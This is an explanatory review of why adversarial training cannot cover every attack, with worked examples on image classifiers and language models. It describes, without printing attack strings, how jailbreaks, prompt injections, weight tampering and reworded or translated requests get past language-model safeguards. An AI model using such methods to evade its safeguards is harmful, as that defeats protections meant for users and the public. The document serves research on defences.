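# Why adversarial training cannot simulate every attack, and how attack-agnostic safeguards try to cover the rest

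## Attacks, threat models and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. While the model learns, an algorithm alters the training inputs to provoke mistakes, and the training then corrects those mistakes. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since adapted it to language models. Its main limit is that it covers only the alterations that someone thought of, turned into an algorithm and had the computing power to run many thousands of times. Attackers are free to try others. It therefore matters how much training against some attacks helps against the rest, and whether a safeguard can work without any examples of attacks.

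### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The early cases it lists include spam filters, which researchers showed in 2004 could be evaded this way. In 2013, Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups independently found a general method that also works on neural networks. It uses the gradient, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in each number in the input would raise the model's error.

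The changes an attacker makes to an input can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by shifting each value in a picture by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Larger shifts left handwritten digits legible to people but raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

Their explanation was that small changes add up. If a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight of average size m and sums the results, then moving every number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With thousands of pixels, this shift is large even though no pixel moves by more than ε. This arithmetic holds for a linear model, but it is less clear whether it explains the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which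 networks behaved less linearly along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes.

### What the attacker may change, and how the attacker searches

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any error at all, or a particular error, such as getting a malicious program past a malware detector. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and knows the defence, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Capabilities must be limited, because an attacker who may do anything can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues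 argue that without such limits, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. Attack success rates also need a stated threat model, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing them across threat models.

The central part of an attacker's capabilities is the attack set, which contains all the changes the attacker is allowed to make. The attack procedure is the algorithm or person that searches this set for a change that works. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Position*, and describe an attack set by its type (the kind of change) and its strength (how much change). They define the ideal attack as the worst change in the set. Nobody can compute it in practice, so every real attack is an approximation.

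Finding a harmful change proves that the model is vulnerable, but a procedure may find none simply because it searched badly. An attacker can defeat a defence either by using a change outside the set the designers considered or by searching that set better than they did.

For images, researchers usually define the set by a distance from the original picture, and three distances recur:

- The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single number. An attacker with an ℓ∞ allowance of ε may alter every pixel value, but none by more than ε.
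- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all changes. An attacker may spend an ℓ1 allowance on one pixel value or spread it over thousands.

Threat models that limit the distance between the original and altered inputs are used for convenience. Carlini and colleagues call them highly limited and say they fit malware badly, because an attacker can change any amount of the file as long as the program still does its damage. They defend using these distances because a model that fails even in this simple setting will almost certainly fail in realistic ones. Success in this setting, however, does not show that a model will withstand realistic attacks.

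### A worked example

A linear classifier with two input numbers is enough to show how much the choice of distance matters. The classifier multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 4, adds the results and a constant, and answers "yes" when the total is positive. Suppose an input whose right answer is "yes" gets a total of 1.2. This total is the input's margin, and an attacker succeeds by pushing it below zero.

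If the attacker has an ℓ∞ allowance of 0.2, the most damaging change lowers both numbers by 0.2. This reduces the margin by 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 1.0, leaving 0.2, so the answer stays correct. The classifier therefore withstands every ℓ∞ attack of that size at this input, regardless of the procedure used to find it.

If the attacker instead has an ℓ1 allowance of 0.35, the best attack uses all of it on the second number, which counts four times as much as the first. This lowers the margin by 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, to −0.2, so the classifier gets the input wrong.

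In general, an ℓ∞ attacker does damage equal to its allowance times the sum of the weights' sizes, while an ℓ1 attacker does damage equal to its allowance times the largest of those sizes. Neither attack set contains the other, so the ℓ1 attacker here is not simply the stronger one. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower both numbers by 0.2, a total change of 0.4 that exceeds the ℓ1 allowance of 0.35. Lowering only the second number by 0.35 is within the ℓ1 allowance but breaks the ℓ∞ limit of 0.2.

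The two sets differ much more for real images. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They allowed changes of up to 0.03 in ℓ∞ or 12 in ℓ1. Changing every number by 0.03 gives a total change of about 92, nearly eight times the ℓ1 limit. An ℓ1 attacker can instead change a dozen numbers from 0 to 1, and each of those changes is more than thirty times the ℓ∞ limit.

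### The training objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x an input, y its correct label, S the attack set, δ a change in S, L the loss and E the average over the data. The inner maximization searches for the change in S that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. If training could drive the inner maximum close to zero, no change in S would fool the model, including changes nobody had tried. The objective specifies the attack set but no procedure for finding attacks.

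A procedure comes in as soon as somebody has to compute the maximum. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point close to the original input, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a small step that raises the loss. For an ℓ∞ set the step moves every number up or down by the same amount α, according to the sign of its gradient:

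x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The projection Π replaces any change outside the attack set with the nearest allowed one. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each number in the altered input to within ε of its original value. The search stops after a fixed number of steps, and the training algorithm updates the weights using the altered input and its correct label. It then computes new attacks for the next batch against the updated weights.

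On the linear classifier, PGD starts from the original input and lowers both numbers by 0.05 per step. After four steps both have fallen by 0.2, and clipping keeps them there. With a standard loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the weight update is proportional to 0.45 at the attacked margin of 0.2, against 0.23 at the original margin of 1.2, so the altered input has about twice as much influence on the weights. Training on it favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum, because that sum determines the ℓ∞ damage, but it doesn't specifically reduce the largest weight. If a classifier had weights (2.5, 2.5) and the same original margin, the ℓ∞ attack would still reduce its margin by 1.0, but the ℓ1 attack would reduce it by only 0.875. ℓ∞ training doesn't favour this classifier, despite its smaller loss under the ℓ1 attack.

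Adversarial training updates the weights at the worst change it finds to each input and ignores the others. The theoretical justification is Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum is reached. The theorem does not strictly apply, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum, as Maini and colleagues point out. Mądry and colleagues add that common network components violate its smoothness conditions. The practical justification is that the adversarial loss does go down during training.

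The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues give an idea of how well this works. They trained a network with seven PGD steps per input and an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Every attack below searches that same set with full access to the network:

| Attack procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 87.3% |
| One-step gradient attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

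Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still handles correctly under the worst change in the attack set. The table gives only an upper bound of 45.8%, because a better search for that change might lower the figure. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. With seven attack steps per update, it needs roughly eight passes through the network where ordinary training needs one.

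Adversarial training can fail if the procedure that searches for attacks uses too little compute. The one-step attack in the table is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained against it and reduced the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from searching for harmful changes. But they measured it only with the attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the allowed changes are large, networks trained this way overfit to the narrow range of changes the method produces and show no robustness to PGD, even though both methods search the same attack set. The procedure also has to suit the attack set. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found standard PGD inefficient for ℓ1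 and had to write a replacement, which changes only the input values with the largest gradients.

Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches the sets it suits by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about gradient searches, but it cannot rule out an isolated harmful change that gradients do not lead to. Only a certificate, a proved lower bound on robustness over the whole set, can rule that out.

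### Language models

Most of these terms carry over to language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attacks on them in terms of the attacker's knowledge, constraints and computing effort, much as the image literature does. The attack set is harder to specify for text, because text is discrete and has no obvious counterpart to changing a pixel's value by 0.03, and because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

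The attacks that matter most here are jailbreaks, prompt injections and tampering. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from the user's task. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly and call this kind indirect.) Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations to remove a safeguard, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The sets of possible attacks have little in common. A jailbreak can be anything a user may submit, a prompt injection can be anything the attacker can plant in the data, and tampering can produce any weights or activations within some region. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*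 (Che, 2025) accordingly tests tampering separately from attacks through the input.

Even tests of tampering need a limit on which attacks count, or the results mean little. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with public weights and counted an attack only if the tampered model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without that condition, some models looked harmful because they had stopped refusing, even though the tampering had also wrecked the abilities that would make their answers useful. The researchers ran nine attacks with 40 trial settings each, which is a search procedure in the sense used above. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

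### Unseen, stronger and adaptive attacks

Suppose the designers of the linear classifier had prepared it for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2. An ℓ∞ change of 0.25 lowers the margin by 1.25 and succeeds. This is a stronger version of an attack they had seen, of the same type but with a higher limit on the size of the change. An attack that searches more within the same limit is also stronger. On handwritten digits, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 PGD steps and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

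The ℓ1 change of 0.35 is an unseen attack, one whose set or procedure played no part in building the defence. It does not break the defence under the rule that Carlini and colleagues propose, because the defence's robustness claim did not cover ℓ1 changes. It does show that the claim was of limited use. The distinction between stronger and unseen attacks is not always sharp. The fast gradient sign method amounts to PGD with a single full-sized step, so PGD could count as either stronger or unseen for a network trained on the one-step attack.

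An adaptive attack differs from both because the attacker studies the finished defence and designs the attack to defeat it, using either a familiar attack set or a new one. An attacker who reads the weights (1, 4) and learns that the designers considered only ℓ∞ attacks will change only the second number.

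## Why the list of attacks cannot be completed

The argument that adversarial training cannot prepare a model for every attack has four premises:

1. Nobody has a formula that describes all harmful changes to an input.
2. Simulating attacks during training is expensive, and the cost grows with the number of attacks.
3. Attackers can combine attacks, so a short list of basic changes yields a very long list of attacks.
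4. Attackers invent new attacks after a model is already in use.

The missing formula and the later invention of new attacks would each leave the list incomplete even with unlimited computing power. The computing power required and the ways attacks can be combined matter more to a designer who only wants to cover known attacks. All four premises hold up fairly well, but some support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

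### No formula describes every harmful change

To train against an attack set, a designer has to write it down in a form that an algorithm can search. The ℓ∞ set takes one line: no number in the picture may move by more than ε. Designers would like to cover something much wider, namely every change after which a person still gives the right answer and the model does not. That depends on what people see in a picture, and nobody has turned it into an equation. Dai and colleagues call the space of possible changes "difficult to mathematically model". The kinds that researchers have already made into attacks include:

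- spatial changes, which shift, rotate or warp the picture;
- colour shifts;
- the distortions of JPEG compression;
- simulated weather;
- patches, which alter one small region without limit and leave the rest alone.

Raising the distance limit does not solve this. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values by 1.0, far above the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 that Maini and colleagues used. A limit of 1.0 would allow the shift, but also every other possible picture, including pictures of something else. Some researchers instead use perceptual distances, which rely on a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. These distances only approximate the set of changes that people don't notice, and a harmful change may be easy to notice, as a patch usually is.

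The premise has to be stated differently for text, because the set of possible jailbreaks is easy to define. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people do not check the inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by keeping changes small. The only limit is the model's context length, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the set contains every string that fits. Nobody can list which of those strings work, and there are far too many to try.

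Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of different strings of 20 tokens is

128,000^20 ≈ 1.4 × 10^102.

Che compares the number of possible strings with the number of particles in the known universe, usually estimated at around 10^80. The number of strings is larger across the typical range of vocabulary sizes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives that range as 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, which corresponds to between 10^89 and 10^103 strings of 20 tokens. Doubling the length to 40 tokens squares the number.

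But a set can be huge and still be searchable. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values. This allows about 10^3780 pictures, far more than the 10^102 strings of 20 tokens. Projected gradient descent still searches them well, because a small change in pixel values usually has a small effect on the loss, which the gradient predicts. For text, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) observes that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour. Testing some strings therefore reveals little about similar ones, and this, more than the number of strings, makes text hard to search.

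### Each training step contains its own search

Adversarial training uses attacks on the model's current weights, so it has to keep finding new ones as they change. This is practical for images, where training with a seven-step search takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Text searches take far more. According to Nasr and colleagues, one widely used search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step. That is 256,000 queries to find a single 20-token suffix, which the attacker appends to a request.

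Suppose a developer wants to run this search once for each of 10,000 training prompts. The table measures the computation in forward passes, meaning single runs of the model on an input. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a backward pass, which computes gradients, as two forward passes, so an ordinary training update on one prompt takes the equivalent of three.

| Training method | One prompt | 10,000 prompts |
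|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 30,000 |
| Seven-step gradient search, as for images | 24 | 240,000 |
| GCG search | about 256,000 | about 2.56 billion |

Training with the text search takes about 85,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and about 10,700 times as much as training with the image search. Jain and colleagues give a larger gap between text and image attacks, a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000. The text attack they tested used 513,000 model evaluations, about twice the figure in the table, and they note that one to five gradient computations can be enough to attack an image.

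The compute required is less daunting in absolute terms. In *HarmBench*, a standard test suite for attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes per GCG search for models with 7 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that rate, 10,000 searches take about 3,300 processor-hours, or 17 days on a machine with eight processors. A large developer can afford this, but it covers only one attack on one version of the model. Ten rounds of fresh attacks would take about 33,000 processor-hours, or around 330,000 for a model with ten times as many parameters, because the compute per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Each additional attack procedure adds to the total. Maini and colleagues estimate that the simple methods for training against several attacks require the standard amount of compute multiplied by the number of attacks.

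Developers therefore simulate attacks less thoroughly than attackers can carry them out. Jain and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of harmful prompts, with no search against the changing model. Mazeika and colleagues did search against the changing model, but only briefly for each prompt. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training, and at each of 500 training steps they took eight prompts from the pool and improved each one with five search steps. The total was 20,000 search steps, equivalent to 40 complete GCG searches. Running a complete search for each of the eight prompts at every training step would have required 4,000 searches, or about 1,300 processor-hours, whereas the whole training run took 128. The shorter searches made the simulated attacker weaker, because each place in the pool received about 111 search steps on average, compared with 500 in a full attack,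 and the procedure reset a fifth of the pool every 50 training steps.

Some methods need less compute, and some of them avoid searching through text altogether. Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations, which vary continuously and so suit gradient methods much better than words do. Still, in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the compute needed for adversarial training "prohibitive at modern scales". For language models used as classifiers, they reduced the compute per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. If adding a second attack doubles the compute, it outweighs this saving, because training against both attacks with the more efficient method still takes 1.4 times as much compute as training against one without it.

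### Attacks combine

An attacker can combine several kinds of change. In the framework of Dai and colleagues, an attacker may search one or more attack sets. If an attacker has n basic changes and applies k of them in a row, with repeats allowed, there are n choices at each position and so n^k sequences. The five kinds of image change listed above give 125 sequences of length three, and twenty basic changes give 3.2 million sequences of length five.

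These counts are upper limits because some sequences have the same effect in a different order, some changes undo each other, and some sequences damage the input so badly that the right answer is lost. If order doesn't matter and the attacker uses each change at most once, the 125 sequences shrink to 10 and the 3.2 million to 15,504. Even 15,504 is far too many to train on one at a time when each attack multiplies the computation required.

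A classifier can withstand two kinds of attack separately and still fail when they are combined. The linear classifier with weights 1 and 4 is an example. Suppose its designers allow for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2 and ℓ1 changes of up to 0.25 to the same input, which has a margin of 1.2. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin by 1.0, as before, and the worst ℓ1 change lowers it by 0.25 × 4 = 1.0, so the classifier withstands either one alone. An attacker who applies both lowers the margin by 2.0 and succeeds. The combined change lowers the first number by 0.2 and the second by 0.45, which puts it outside both sets, so a search of either set would not find it.

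The limits on how much an attacker may change an input are meant to approximate the changes that leave the right answer intact, and two such changes in a row often leave it intact as well. For example, a photograph that someone rotates slightly and then compresses still shows the same thing. An attacker who combines changes this way does, strictly speaking, have a larger allowance, but often stays within what the limits were meant to permit.

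Attackers of language models already combine techniques. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models against a published collection of eight ways to disguise a harmful request, one of which combines two of the others. How much a combination improves an attacker's chances depends on the model and on which attacks are combined.

### New attacks appear after deployment

A trained model stays the same until someone updates it, while attackers keep developing new methods. Jain and colleagues recount that early attackers of language models relied on manual trial and error because optimisation algorithms worked poorly on discrete text. By 2023 researchers had built text optimisers that worked, including GCG. Developers who finished training a model in 2022 could not have trained it against GCG, whatever their budget. In early 2024 Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 attack methods from 12 papers.

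A new attack does not necessarily threaten every defence. If a model handles every change in some set correctly, a new method of searching that set will find no errors. Maini and colleagues noted in 2020 that more advanced attacks had overturned the robustness claims made for many defences, but that training with projected gradient descent had held up empirically.

Dai and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as a collection of attack sets that can only grow. They think it unlikely that a single model can be reasonably robust to all current and future types of attack. Nasr and colleagues go further, writing that real attacks will "inevitably" differ from the examples used in training because the attacker's task is open-ended. Both claims are unproven generalisations from a decade in which researchers kept finding new kinds of attack, but it would be odd to plan as if they had stopped.

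### Searching a set instead of listing its members

The most important objection is that adversarial training does not need a list of attacks. It trains the model against the worst change in the attack set, and searching for that change also covers the milder ones. The linear classifier withstands all of the infinitely many ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, even though they were never listed. The same reasoning weakens the n^k argument, since a designer who can describe all sequences of five changes may be able to search them without training on all 3.2 million.

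This objection is correct but incomplete, and there is evidence for it. Nasr and colleagues broke three language-model defences that relied on training with adversarial examples. They attribute the failures to training on pre-computed or weak attacks, which had also caused earlier image defences to fail. In their reading of the image research, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack optimised there.

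That last condition is the first limit on the objection, because a search can find only changes in the set it covers. The ℓ1 change of 0.35 that defeated the linear classifier was outside the ℓ∞ set, so searching for ℓ∞ changes could never have found it. Designers can add ℓ1 changes to the set once they think of them, but they then have a list of attack sets instead of individual changes, and this list is open-ended for the same reasons as before.

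The search also has to be strong. Image networks trained against a weak one-step search could fail completely against a better search of the same set. Text searches are weaker relative to what attackers can do. On a selected group of defences and test scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a human attack competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer can't have 500 people attack a model throughout its training, so a language model trains against a weaker opponent than it is likely to face.

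Language models add a further problem, because the search for attacks usually starts from a fixed set of prompts and explores only the area around each one. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The algorithm may miss the worst small change to a training prompt, or the training prompts may not represent what people write. The paper argues that current methods handle the first problem well but neglect the second. As a result, a model may refuse a request that contains an optimised attack string, then comply when someone rewords or translates the same request. People can find these failures without a sophisticated search, because the prompts that cause them are ordinary sentences unlike anything in the training data.

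### Raising the attacker's cost

A different reply is that a defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack, as locks and passwords are. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the computation needed to break a system. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can manage. Jain and colleagues also considered a defence valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attacker needs.

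Raising the attacker's cost is a reasonable goal, but it is weaker than robustness, and designers should say so. A claim of robustness means that none of the changes in the attack set works, while a claim about cost means that an attacker who spends less than B succeeds at most a fraction p of the time. The claim about cost needs actual values for B and p, and an argument that the attackers of concern would not spend more than B. An amount that deters a spammer may not deter someone who wants help with a weapon.

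The claim also has to hold for the successful attack that needs the least compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and measured the average compute each attack needed to succeed on half of the test requests. From the smaller model to the larger, the figure rose from 20 to 400 trillion operations for GCG, partly because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes more compute to run. For the ready-made disguises it rose only from 8 to 23 trillion. An attacker will presumably choose the disguises, so the larger model's protection amounts to at most 23 trillion operations, however well it resists GCG.

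These amounts are also small. In the same experiments, GCG runs limited to ten steps took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. The faster attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. Nasr and colleagues contrast this sort of obstacle with cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computation than any existing technology can deliver. They would not consider a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

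Attackers can also reuse their work. Jain and colleagues note that someone can develop an attack on a model with public weights and then use it against a commercial one. How well this works varies, and in Ehghaghi and colleagues' transfer test, only 15% of such attacks succeeded within ten steps. But one success may be enough, since attackers can copy the attack string without searching again. The developer, by contrast, has to repeat the search for every training prompt and every new version of the model.

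### Whether a varied sample is enough

Adversarial training may not need a complete list of attacks. An image classifier can recognise new dogs without training on every possible photograph of a dog. Similarly, if attacks resemble each other closely enough, training on a varied sample might protect a model against the rest. None of the four premises rules this out, and the evidence so far is mixed.

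The best evidence that different attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses comes from Che, who ran 11 attacks on 65 versions of a language model that researchers had trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biology. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how much knowledge each attack restored in each version. The attacks' results would have been largely unrelated if each had exploited a different weakness. Testing with strong attacks could also partly substitute for testing with unfamiliar ones. The better of two types of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks in 64 of the 65 versions, and in 60 it restored at least as much as an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the research team.

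This is encouraging, but all 65 versions derive from the same original model, and 64 of them are successive snapshots from eight training methods, so one would expect them to fail in similar ways. The 89% also describes typical variation, and the remaining 11% leaves room for the exceptions an attacker looks for. Most importantly, the study shows that models vulnerable to one attack tend to be vulnerable to others, but it does not show that fixing one weakness fixes the rest.

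Hu and colleagues tried to make the sample more varied. They used a type of language model that can work backwards from a harmful response to prompts likely to produce it, generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful request, and kept the 16 most effective. They then ran adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts and report much better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on average (in a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions), then the average worst-case loss on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the same average on real ones. But nobody knows the true distribution of real prompts, so nobody can check ε. The guarantee also covers only an average over prompts that occur naturally, and an attacker can pick a rare one.

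Direct tests of training give mixed results. The model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG became more robust to every attack they tried, which supports training on a sample of attacks. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, however, and the researchers suggest that training may need several diverse attacks. For images, Dai and colleagues cite a broad benchmark that included methods trained on multiple attacks and methods meant to generalise to new ones. Against the most damaging attack in the benchmark, the best method was only 3.3% robust. Training on a varied sample can therefore greatly improve a model's average performance and still leave one attack that nearly always works, and an attacker needs to find only that one.

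## Whether training against one attack protects against another

Training on a sample of attacks is enough only if training against one attack also makes a model robust to others. Researchers have measured this transfer most systematically on image classifiers. Protection often transfers well between similar attacks, and occasionally completely. But in the broadest comparison so far, each of 16 defences almost always failed against at least one attack. Heavier training against a single attack can also make a model less robust to others.

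### A score for transfer

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of transfer because some attacks are harder to resist than others. If a model gets 30% of pictures right under simulated snow, that could be a failure, or it could be close to the best that any known training achieves. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore divided a model's accuracy by the accuracy of specialists, which are models trained against the very attack in question. Their Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness score, or UAR, covers six strengths of an attack A, from ε1 to ε6:

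UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε1) + … + Acc(A, ε6)] / [ATA(A, ε1) + … + ATA(A, ε6)]

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at a given strength. ATA, short for adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy any specialist reached at that strength. A score of 100 means the model resists the attack as well as the specialists do. In a hypothetical case with two strengths, a model with accuracies of 60% and 20% would score 100 × 80/130, or about 62, if the best specialists reached 80% and 50%. Its average accuracy would be only 40%, so the score is not the percentage of pictures the model classifies correctly.

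Whether robustness seems to transfer can depend on the range of attack strengths tested. One network that Kang and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes seemed to resist elastic attacks, which warp the picture, as long as the warping was mild. Tests with stronger warping showed that the robustness had not transferred.

"Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries" reports results for 48 networks trained against eight attacks, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, averages the UAR over six attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG distortions, fog, snow, and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with a striped texture. All six are unseen attacks for a network trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. The attacker had to obtain one particular wrong answer, picked at random, so the accuracies are probably higher than they would be if any error counted. The same applies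 to the networks trained against each attack, whose accuracy UAR divides by.

### Heavier training can reduce transfer

The table gives Kang and colleagues' results for networks of the same design. Training strengths are on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
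| ℓ∞, strength 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, strength 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, strength 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, strength 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, strength 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training transferred substantially to unseen attacks, tripling the mean score on them from 14.0 to 42.3. Increasing the training strength from 4 to 32 raised the ℓ∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but cut the mean score on the unseen attacks to 31.8. A designer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have thought the defence was still improving.

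Kang and colleagues suggest that the fall occurs because strong ℓ∞ training fits the network closely to ℓ∞ changes at the expense of everything else. A network that misreads more unaltered pictures will also misread more altered ones, but this does not seem to explain the fall, since the network trained on ℓ2 changes of 4,800 had even lower accuracy on unaltered pictures and still scored 50.5.

The best ℓ2 training reached a mean of 50.7 and, compared with ordinary training, helped substantially against every attack except fog. Part of its advantage may be that an ℓ2 limit covers both small changes spread across the whole picture and large changes to a few numbers. Each picture in these experiments consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 6 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2,330, so an ℓ2 limit of 2,400 includes every ℓ∞ change of strength 6. The same limit also lets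 an attacker change 88 numbers by the full 255, which no ℓ∞ limit in the table allows. Overlap between the sets of allowed changes is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the training also helped against elastic warping, Gabor noise and snow, which Kang and colleagues describe as extremely different in nature from ℓ2 changes.

A mean of 50.7 also leaves a large gap, since the best scores on individual attacks were all above 80 and often above 90.

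### The later version of the benchmark

A heavily revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the original title and date but cites work from as late as 2023. It has nineteen attacks other than ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. The researchers designed eighteen of these, including some from the first version, such as snow and Gabor noise. The new attacks include one that overlays wood-grain rings and one that imitates a corrupted image file. The main score is now the average accuracy over eight core attacks, no longer divided by specialists' accuracy, so the new scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

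ℓ2 training again came out ahead. With the full 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same network design averaged 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after ℓ∞ training and 13.9% after ℓ2 training. But the difference between 10.0% and 13.9% comes from a single attack. Under JPEG distortions the ℓ2-trained network kept 39.7% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the two are practically level, at 10.2% and 10.4%. Both are also close to useless against some of the attacks, with accuracies below 1% when the attacker overlays coloured polygons.

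In the revised version, ℓ∞ results improve steadily with training strength, from 6.4% at strength 2 to 10.0% at strength 8. The results stop at strength 8, where the decline began in the original experiments, so they don't show whether heavier ℓ∞ training reduces transfer.

Networks can also resist unseen attacks without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2, a large network that had never trained on adversarial examples, averaged 19.2% on the core attacks, even though it got no pictures right under ℓ∞ changes of strength 4. That average is higher than the 13.9% above, although the comparison favours ConvNeXt-V2, which is newer, larger and trained on more data. ℓ∞ robustness, the usual measure in this research, can therefore be a bad guide to robustness in general.

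### A bound on how much worse an unseen attack can be

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to one set of attacks guarantees robustness to a larger one. They call the set used in training the source, S, and the set available to the attacker the target, T. Let L_S be the average loss under the worst input change in S, and L_T the average loss under the worst input change in T. If S contains T, then L_T cannot exceed L_S, so training against S also covers T. The difficult case is when T contains all of S and other attacks as well.

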